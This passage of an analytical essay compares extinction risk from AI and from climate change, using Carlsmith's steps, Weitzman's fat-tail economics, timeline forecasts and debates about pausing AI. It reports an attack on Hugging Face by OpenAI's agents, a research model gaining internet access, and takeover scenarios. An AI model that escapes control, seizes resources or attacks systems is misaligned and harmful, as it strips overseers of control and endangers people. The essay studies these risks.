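Some scenarios do not require a hostile AI system. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways that AI might lead to the death of all or almost all people by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrates each class with an invented story. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, announced his move to AI safety straight after receiving a Fields Medal and founded the institute that Gowers advises.

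| Who intends to kill | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, and cover farmland with solar panels and machinery until most people starve |
| States | Countries leave their borders to drones with automatic rules for retaliation, and each clash sets off a larger one |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments, and one of them releases a disease |
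| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity gone rehearse an attack in simulated worlds |
| AI systems | AI systems win a war for control, build an economy that can do without people, and use the survivors as raw material |

The classes cover every possibility as a matter of logic, because any killing is either intended by someone or not. This does not show that any class is likely. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask how, and they give no probabilities.

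Some of the stories would also fail RAND's test, because an escalating drone war that killed "almost all humans" might still leave the few thousand survivors who could rebuild the species. The story in which nobody intends to kill is harder to dismiss this way, since an economy with no use for farmland could keep expanding into every refuge. That story conflicts with RAND's finding that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but RAND looked only at diseases, bombs and gases. The story's weakness is that people would have to give robots legal rights, then votes, then farmland, over several years, without reversing course while they still could.

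Carlsmith's chain mainly covers the last class, in which AI systems themselves seek power. He explicitly leaves out cases where AI gives people dangerous abilities. Someone who accepts the 5 percent estimate should therefore put the total risk from AI somewhat higher, as Aird argued about Ord's figure. But the deaths that Critch and Tsimerman attribute to states or terrorists also fall partly under the risks of war and disease, so an analyst who lists those hazards separately must avoid counting the deaths twice.

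How much does the final step matter to the ranking? On Ord's definition it matters little, because a permanent loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe. It matters more to someone who counts deaths. AI needed about a 1 percent chance of extinction to match Bressler's 83 million deaths from 4.1°C of warming. If the chance of losing control is 5.4 percent, as Carlsmith's first five steps imply, extinction would have to follow in at least

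0.01 / 0.054 ≈ 19 percent

of those cases. With the 9 million deaths at 2.4°C, 2 percent would be enough. RAND's findings do not settle whether the true share is above or below either figure.

### Evidence of harm, or of extinction potential?

Heatwaves and floods hardly change the odds that warming will end humanity, because people expected them whether or not it will. If Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the attack on Hugging Face was predictable, it was predictable because persistent models often pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend, which is the behaviour that Carlsmith's third step is about. The attack should likewise hardly change the estimate of a reader who already believed this about models, but a reader who had expected training and testing to prevent such behaviour should raise their estimate of the risk from AI.

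Suppose that such an attack was three times as likely if safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. The 3 is invented for the example. Carlsmith's 40 percent means odds of 40 to 60, and

(40 / 60) × 3 = 2,

or a probability of 67 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the total rises from 5.1 to about 8.6 percent. Further incidents of the same kind would add less each time, as further heatwaves do, and even certainty about this step would bring the total only to about 13 percent.

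Incidents can also lower the estimates for the later steps. Carlsmith doubted the fourth step partly because smaller failures would come first and give people a chance to respond. A frightening attack that kills nobody is the best kind of warning, provided companies and governments act on it.

If the first four steps were all certain, the total would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 percent, and would depend mostly on whether a failure grows until people lose power for good. Carlsmith puts the probability of that at 40 percent and Thorstad at half a percent, and no incident so far shows which estimate is better. Still assuming the first four steps are certain, Thorstad's figures for the last two would give a total of about 0.5 percent, five times Ord's estimate for climate change. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate would therefore also have to doubt the earlier steps to rank climate change above AI,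 and evidence about those steps has been accumulating.

The attack did trivial harm compared with the roughly 4 million deaths that Carlson attributes to climate change. It is relevant to extinction only because it tests one part of a possible route there, which most floods do not. Direct evidence on the fifth step would be different, such as a system that kept control of computers, money or weapons while capable people who knew about it tried to take them back, and that kept more of them with each attempt.

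## Does uncertainty raise both risks?

We cannot tell from AI incidents so far whether people could regain control of a runaway system, or from heatwaves whether civilisation could survive 6°C of warming. Some people conclude from this uncertainty that the danger is small, and others that it is larger than it looks. Economists had this argument about climate change years before it became common for AI, and they expressed it mathematically.

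### Fat tails

We usually have fairly good evidence about the middle of a range of possible outcomes and little about the extremes, or tails. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or bell curve, extreme values quickly become so rare that nobody needs to plan for them. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a normally distributed quantity is more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above its average only 0.13 percent of the time. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly as values become more extreme.

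In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman fitted a fat-tailed curve and a thin-tailed curve to the same estimates of climate sensitivity.

| Climate sensitivity above | Thin tail (normal) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

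The curves give the same probabilities at 3°C and 4.5°C, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000. On the fat-tailed curve, each doubling of the temperature divides the probability by only about eight.

The IPCC has since put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at 5 percent. When both curves are refitted to that figure and a median of 3°C, the chance of a sensitivity above 10°C is about 0.2 percent on the fat-tailed curve and 4 in a billion on the thin-tailed curve. Better evidence has cut the fat-tailed figure to about a sixth of what it was, but the result now depends even more on the choice of curve.

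In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, the economist John Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability below 5 percent. Most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, also have a less than 5 percent chance of happening in any one year.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under certain conditions, the expected loss from a possible catastrophe outweighs everything else in the calculation, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Strictly, what becomes infinite is the amount that people today should give up to provide one more certain unit of consumption in about two hundred years. The theorem needs three assumptions:

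1. Losses have no limit, so climate damage could push consumption as close to zero as one likes.
2. People are averse to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^−η, where C is consumption relative to today's and η measures the aversion. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption.
3. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and people must estimate this from a limited number of observations.

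The third assumption produces the fat tail. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, someone who doesn't know its width has to average over many possible widths, and the wider curves add probability to extreme outcomes. More observations make the tail fall faster, but no finite number of them makes it thin.

To see where the infinity comes from, let x measure the loss, so that consumption falls to e^−x of today's level. An extra unit of consumption is then worth e^(ηx), while the probability falls only in proportion to 1/x^m, where m is larger the more people know. The contribution of each size of loss is proportional to

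e^(ηx) / x^m.

For large losses, the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom whatever the value of m, so the contributions of all possible losses add up to infinity.

With η = 2 and m = 10, for example, the fraction is 0.002 at x = 5, 0.05 at x = 10 and about 23,000 at x = 20. But at x = 20, someone who now lives on $50,000 a year would have a hundredth of a cent a year, so the infinity comes from losses that nobody could survive.

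Weitzman knew this, and set a minimum level of consumption below which everybody dies. The minimum depends on λ, the value society places on avoiding its own destruction, as a multiple of its present consumption. With η = 2, his equations imply that removing a probability p of destruction is worth this share of consumption:

pλ / (1 + pλ).

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and p is 0.5 percent, which gives 5/6, or 83 percent. If λ is 100, roughly the figure economists use for one person's life, the answer drops to 33 percent. The result is no longer infinite, but it depends on λ, and nobody knows the value of λ.

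Weitzman used the theorem to criticize economic models whose results favored cutting emissions gradually and letting carbon dioxide approach 700 parts per million. The models' usual damage formula put the cost of 10°C of warming at 19 percent of world output. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for two centuries, people would then be 44 times richer than today with that warming, instead of 55 times richer without it. Weitzman found this unbelievable, though he acknowledged that the formula's designer had never meant it for such high temperatures. He wanted lower emissions, more research on the worst outcomes, and economists who admitted how much their results depended on guesses about the tail, but he did not want governments to spend everything they had on the climate.

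### The replies

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who designed the formula, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that Weitzman's way of valuing losses has absurd consequences. For example, if zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000.

Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not produce the infinity. People must also be very averse to risk, and how averse depends on how fat the tail is. To measure the tail, he examined falls in income per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a tail like the one he found, η would have to be about 4 or more, twice the value Weitzman used. His data are useful evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about a global one. When Liberia's economy collapsed, other countries could still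 trade with it and send aid, which would be impossible if the whole world's economy collapsed.

Nordhaus's other main argument was that past climates limit how hot the Earth can get. He calculated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide could cause at most about 12°C of warming. In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concluded that no universal rule determines when economists can rely on cost-benefit analysis.

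Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds the argument from temperature unconvincing, because a limit on warming does not limit the damage. The standard damage formulas leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would fall to zero at some temperature the planet has any chance of reaching, the expected loss is infinite again.

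Millner accepts the objection about valuing losses. If the destruction of humanity is only finitely bad, the theorem fails, and small enough probabilities no longer affect the choice between policies. But someone still has to decide how bad it is, and in one of his calculations, changing the parameter that controls this from 0.001 to 1 changed the result by a factor of about 100 million.

Weitzman's formula can also take Ord's estimates, if every existential catastrophe counts as total destruction:

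| Value of λ | Share of consumption worth paying to remove the AI risk (1 in 10) | The same for climate change (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

These shares are not budgets, because no real policy would remove either risk completely. The gap between them narrows as λ rises, because neither can exceed 100%, but their order stays the same because the share always rises with p. The argument from fat tails supports spending much more on climate change, but it doesn't show that climate change is the greater risk.

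### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can predict where AI will lead, and that people should go ahead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in an essay called *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as Alexander describes it, is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching, few people would find it reassuring that nobody knew what it would do.

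The political scientist James Fearon asked how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They think even someone who considers the warnings about AI probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

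This is a good answer to anyone who calls the risk negligible because it is unknown, as Hattiangadi and colleagues come close to doing. But ignorance does not support a high number either. Alexander suggests giving a 50 percent chance to a statement we know nothing about. By that rule, extinction by AI gets 50 percent if the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, but 33 percent if we split survival into keeping control of AI and losing it. The rule also gives extinction by climate change 50 percent, so it cannot rank the two risks.

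Alexander based his own estimate for AI, which was 33 percent at the time, on arguments about what such systems might do, not on that rule. Thorstad starts instead from a probability near zero. Because AI has no agreed reference class, neither starting point is clearly right. Someone defending 10 percent, or one in a million, has to give reasons specific to AI.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

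Uncertainty does have a definite effect on very small estimates. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. Suppose that such an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. Scientists make serious mistakes far more often than that, so most of the remaining risk may lie in the chance that the argument is wrong. In general,

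P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Flaws of this kind do occur. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert.

The formula works for both AI and climate change. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in a model that puts the AI risk at 0.01 percent, and gives the other 10 percent to a model that puts it at 10 percent:

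0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.010, or about 1 percent.

For climate change, suppose the same person is 95 percent confident in a risk of 0.001 percent, which is Halstead's figure, and gives 5 percent to a risk of 1 percent:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05 percent.

AI comes out about twenty times higher. These inputs are only illustrations, and other choices close the gap or reverse it:

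| Inputs | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Alarming climate model gives 20% instead of 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Alarming AI model gets 0.4% of the confidence instead of 10% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Both alarming models give 10% and get 10% of the confidence | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AI: 5% confidence in a risk of 5%. Climate: 20% confidence in a risk of 2% | 0.26% | 0.40% |

The reassuring models hardly affect these totals. Multiplying the lower climate figure by ten would raise the first climate total only from 0.05 to 0.06 percent. Which risk ranks higher depends almost entirely on how much confidence each alarming model deserves and how high a risk it gives. In the last row, climate change comes first even though no input has changed by more than a factor of four.

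Very low estimates are therefore hard to hold with confidence. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate for AI is right, rather than Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, the risk is about 1 in 20,000. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for climate change is less sensitive to this kind of doubt, but a 1 percent chance that Ord's 1 in 1,000 is right would roughly double it.

A high estimate can be wrong too, and allowing for that lowers it. Suppose each of Ord's estimates has a 20 percent chance of resting on a bad argument, and that the risk is 1 percent if it does. The AI estimate then falls from 10 to 8.2 percent, while the climate estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.28 percent. The AI estimate is now about 29 times the climate estimate, down from 100 times. As long as both estimates get the same allowance for error, the gap shrinks but the order cannot reverse. To rank climate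 change first this way, a critic has to show that the climate estimate is more likely to be wrong than the AI estimate, or that the risk would be higher for climate change than for AI if both estimates were wrong.

The method is also easy to abuse. Anyone can invent a frightening model, claim it deserves 1 percent of our confidence, and so raise the total estimate of risk. A model therefore needs some evidence before it gets any weight, which brings back the question of what evidence there is.

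### Do people apply the argument to both risks?

Ord allows for uncertainty in both risks, at least in part, since his climate estimate already includes unknown mechanisms. Halstead is less even-handed. He takes his estimate of AI risk from a survey of researchers, whose answers already include their doubts, but his estimate of 1 in 100,000 for climate change leaves little room for the possibility that his own models are wrong.

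Some critics of the ranking instead hold AI to a stricter standard than climate change. Hattiangadi and colleagues accept that climate change poses an existential risk without a full account of how it would cause extinction, but they demand such an account for AI. Kemp and colleagues' case for studying the worst climate outcomes would also support studying the worst AI outcomes.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible rivals to climate change. He thought climate change more worrying than any of them, but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons for only two: genetically modified crops worried him less because natural selection has already tried out countless genetic changes, and asteroids because astronomers know how often large ones hit the Earth. No similar reason applies to AI. In Weitzman's model, less knowledge means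 a fatter tail, so the theorem gives at least as much cause for concern about AI as about the climate.

### Does physics limit only one of them?

People who apply the argument mainly to AI reply that physics and past climates limit how far the Earth can warm, while nobody has found a comparable limit on what AI systems could do. Millner also describes a limit on the speed of warming. The oceans absorb heat slowly, and the time the climate needs to adjust grows with the square of its sensitivity. If a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually caused 10°C of warming instead of 3°C, the full effect would take about eleven times as long to arrive. So the warming by any given date would have an upper limit even if the eventual warming had none.

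AI faces constraints too. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. This could slow an AI system down, but nobody has shown that it would keep people in control.

The lack of a known limit on AI is a real difference from climate change, but it supports a weaker conclusion than some defenders of ranking AI higher want. Millner's reply to Nordhaus shows that a limit on temperature does not limit how badly societies respond, and most of the uncertainty about a climate catastrophe is now about that response. Without a known limit on AI, nobody can rule out a high probability of catastrophe the way physicists can nearly rule out boiling oceans, but this doesn't make a catastrophe likely. The difference is a reason to give the alarming AI model more weight than the alarming climate model,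 but it does not determine how much more.

### When is a probability too small to matter?

If every small chance of a vast loss counts in full, the argument has no natural end. Take the speculative estimate of 10³⁰ future people. A 1 in 10²¹ chance of losing them all amounts to

10³⁰ × 10⁻²¹ = 10⁹,

or a billion expected lives, more than ten times Bressler's 83 million deaths from severe warming. Yet nobody could tell a chance of 1 in 10²¹ from one a thousand times smaller. Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes also included strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, and on this arithmetic they could outrank everything else.

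One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Weitzman disliked this because any threshold is arbitrary and it treats a small, poorly known probability as exactly zero. Another remedy is to cap the loss, such as by counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million then implies at most 1,640 expected deaths from AI, and Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 implies at most 82,000 from climate change. Someone who accepts the cap and both estimates should worry far more about heatwaves and tuberculosis than about extinction from AI or climate change.

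Ord's estimates are not tiny in this sense. Even with the cap, his 1 in 1,000 for climate change amounts to as many as 8.2 million expected deaths. The objection about tiny probabilities therefore applies to people who think the risk is tiny and still rank it first, but not to those who accept Ord's figures.

### Precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when caution should replace this kind of arithmetic. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapted conditions from John Rawls under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

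- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The risky options could lead to outcomes that nobody should accept.
- The possible outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thought climate change might qualify. Scientists can give probabilities for warming but not for the collapse of societies, so it meets the first condition in part. The second condition is plausible for rich countries, which could give up some growth without great hardship, but much less plausible for countries where many people still lack electricity. A lasting collapse would certainly be unacceptable. Whether it is realistic depends on the steps from failed harvests to general breakdown, for which there is little evidence.

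AI fits the first condition better than climate change does, because its probabilities have even less support, and a permanent loss of control would clearly meet the third. The second is harder to meet, because people who expect AI to cure diseases or end poverty care a great deal about those gains, and somebody dying of cancer might not be able to wait for them. The condition fits a delay better than a permanent ban, since a delay could postpone most of the gains rather than lose them. Critics and defenders also disagree about the fourth condition, whether the AI scenario is realistic.

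A government that thinks both hazards meet the conditions has a reason to be careful about each. But it has no way to decide which should come first, because the worst outcome is the same for both and the principle excludes the probabilities that might distinguish them.

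## How fast each threat could arrive, and the time left to respond

In May 2023, shortly after he left Google to speak freely about AI, Geoffrey Hinton called climate change a huge risk but said that AI "might end up being more urgent", according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). One reason was that people already know the remedy for climate change. They can stop burning carbon, and then "eventually things will be okay". Hinton said it wasn't clear what anyone should do about AI.

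Some people who rank AI first make a broader version of this argument. A slow hazard gives people time to notice the damage, find the cause and correct their mistakes, and a fast one may not. After the first clear warning, people must agree on a response and carry it out before the catastrophe becomes impossible to prevent. If they have decades to do this for climate change and months for AI, governments that need ten years to act could still deal with climate change but would be too late for AI.

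### How quickly the climate changes

Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, so each decade adds

10 × 42 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.19°C.

Other greenhouse gases and the removal of air pollution that had a cooling effect raise the current rate of warming to about 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, another degree would take about 37 years, long enough that most cars and many power stations would need replacing anyway.

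If net carbon dioxide emissions fell to zero, the warming they cause would nearly stop. The oceans are still warming in response to the heat that the air already traps, which would raise the surface temperature further. But oceans and forests would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so the air would trap less heat. These effects roughly cancel, and the IPCC expects the temperature to stay within about 0.3°C of its level for decades afterwards.

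Hinton was therefore right that the remedy works, although "okay" is generous. The planet would stay close to its peak temperature for centuries, because 15 to 40 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will still be in the air after 1,000 years. Some damage would also continue after the temperature levelled off. Past certain thresholds, called tipping points, a change keeps itself going. A 2022 review in Science, led by the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay, estimated where these thresholds lie and how long the changes would take:

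| System at risk | Threshold, best estimate and range | Time to play out, best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1 to 2°C) | 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3°C) | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1 to 3°C) | 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2 to 6°C) | 100 years |
| Atlantic circulation | 4°C (1.4 to 8°C) | 50 years |

Warming has already reached about 1.5°C, so we may be crossing some of these thresholds now. Ice sheets melt so slowly that one might survive a brief overshoot, but a lasting overshoot could commit future generations to metres of sea-level rise before the rise alarmed anyone. The time left to prevent the damage is therefore much shorter than the time until people feel it.

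### How AI research could speed itself up

The pace of AI depends largely on whether AI systems can take over improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do more of the research and produce better systems, which then do still more of it. Its 22 co-authors include Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

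An AI workforce could be enormous. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models produce. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. That gives

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Chan's group allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

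More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas run out. In Chan's model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Past estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 2^−0.39, or 76 percent, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, nine doublings take

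4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as now, and five weeks would bring as much as a year does today. But the answer depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers:

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Chan's average) | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 0 | The same | 40 months |
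| −0.2 | 15% longer | 75 months |

The estimates cover three fields of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. The model starts only after AI has taken over all the research, and it leaves out limits on computing power and data. Chan's group also lists tasks that are hard to automate and training runs of three months or more as obstacles, but admits there is little direct evidence about either.

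Chan's group extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which suggests that it could handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They think people should take full automation within a few years seriously, a more cautious claim than the prediction of full automation by 2028 that Hattiangadi and colleagues attribute to their paper. The trend is uncertain. If AI could do one working day's research in September 2026 and the length kept doubling every three months, as it has since 2024, seven doublings would bring it to 128 working days by mid-2028. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only eight.

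### The forecasts of November 2026

There is some direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

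Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Doubling the pace is also far short of a tenfold increase.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited METR's findings when he announced that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. How fast AI had come to solve famous problems in mathematics impressed him. Toby Ord objected that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that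 this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory.

Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it around a 20 percent chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

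Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and recently joined its board, is even more worried. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that an AI system powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless companies slow down.

These forecasts are not independent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's report led many people to revise their dates, so part of the shift comes from one piece of evidence that most of them have read. Some disagreements about AI risk are larger than the one about timing. Kokotajlo's probability is roughly three times Erdil's, whereas Carlsmith's and Thorstad's estimates of the chance that a failure would grow until humanity lost all power differ by a factor of 80.

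### AI as a normal technology

Even if AI's abilities grow very quickly, their effects might not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect rapid improvement but think how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them.

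Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that in some fields people take decades to adopt an invention widely.

They also doubt that present systems can do open-ended research. Kapoor's group asked AI agents to produce research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Chan's group cites a more successful automated system, whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. The two results are compatible, and neither supports the claim that AI can already replace researchers. But both come from particular systems at one moment in a fast-changing field.

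The argument about adoption is strong against forecasts that AI will transform medicine or the economy within a year or two, but weaker against warnings about loss of control, which could begin inside the company that builds the system. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them. An AI system could still take years to gain the physical means that RAND's team thought it would need to cause human extinction. But Ord would date the catastrophe to the moment people permanently lost control, which might come much earlier.

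The danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate over AI safety should centre on one. Carlsmith doesn't assume one in any of the six steps, which cover the period up to 2070. If AI develops slowly, people still have to correct its faults, but they have longer to do it.

### Do people use the time they have?

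Climate change suggests that a long warning does not ensure an adequate response. Governments have had about fifty years of serious warnings, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since the late 1970s. People pay for emission cuts now, while most of the benefit comes later and much of it goes to other countries, so each government has a reason to wait.

People made some use of the time they had to respond to climate change. Solar panels became cheap and expected emissions fell, but this took researchers and engineers decades. If the same warming had taken ten years, people would have faced it with the technology of the 1970s.

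A sudden threat can also make people respond faster. Several companies had vaccines against Covid-19 within a year of the first cases. But this helps only if people can still act when the shock comes, and a fast threat may bring only one shock.

AI could itself shorten the time needed to respond. Chan and colleagues suggest that in a mostly digital field such as computer security, AI might speed up defence as much as attack. Biology is less favourable to defence because, although AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads on its own, while people have to make and deliver each dose of a vaccine. Governments may be the slowest part of the response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

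There is also a risk of counting speed twice. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate already allows for people's efforts to respond, and Carlsmith's fifth step allows for their attempts to contain the problem. Someone who accepts either estimate can't raise it because AI moves fast without new evidence that it will move faster than Ord or Carlsmith expected. METR's findings may be such evidence, but only as far as they apply outside one company and beyond well-defined tasks.

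### How far people could halt each hazard

Hinton doubted in 2023 that anyone could halt AI. He called a proposed six-month pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that China would carry on if the United States stopped, as Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. He wanted companies to continue developing AI and to put comparable resources into making it safe.

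In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's November account of its safety measures, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

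No country could stop burning fossil fuels that quickly without cutting off most of its power, heating and transport. In this narrow sense AI is much easier to halt, since a few companies do most of the leading work in their own data centres. But OpenAI's pauses were short and voluntary, and they left Hinton's point about China unresolved.

Partial action also works differently for the two hazards. A country that cuts its emissions by a billion tonnes slightly reduces warming, whatever other countries do. But if one company stops developing dangerous AI while a rival continues, the pause may only delay the danger or change who causes it. Nobody can reliably recall software once others have copied it. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could steal a system halfway through an intelligence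 explosion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, rather than halt. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

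In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the loop that Chan's group describes. He still thinks stopping or pausing development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei's interests deserve the same scrutiny as Jaan Tallinn's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A speed limit could protect Anthropic's lead. That doesn't mean the danger is unreal, but it is a good reason for governments to set the limit and for outsiders to check compliance.

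### Urgency and size

A less likely threat can deserve earlier action. Suppose a fast hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with half of that risk in the next five years, and a slow hazard has a 5 percent chance, all of it after 2060. A safety programme would halve whatever risk remains when it begins.

| Hazard | Risk removed by starting now | Risk removed by starting in five years |
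|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points |
| Slow | 2.5 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |

People who can start only one programme now should start with the fast hazard, even though the slow one is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe. They would then have to start the programme for the slow hazard on time, and the history of climate policy gives little reason to expect that they would.

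Action on climate change is urgent even if the worst effects are a century away, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Future governments can't easily undo the warming from five more years of emissions, and new coal plants built in that time may run for decades.

The table is also based on the assumption that a programme started today would work. Amodei thinks slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause, although Patel says Erdil agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan.

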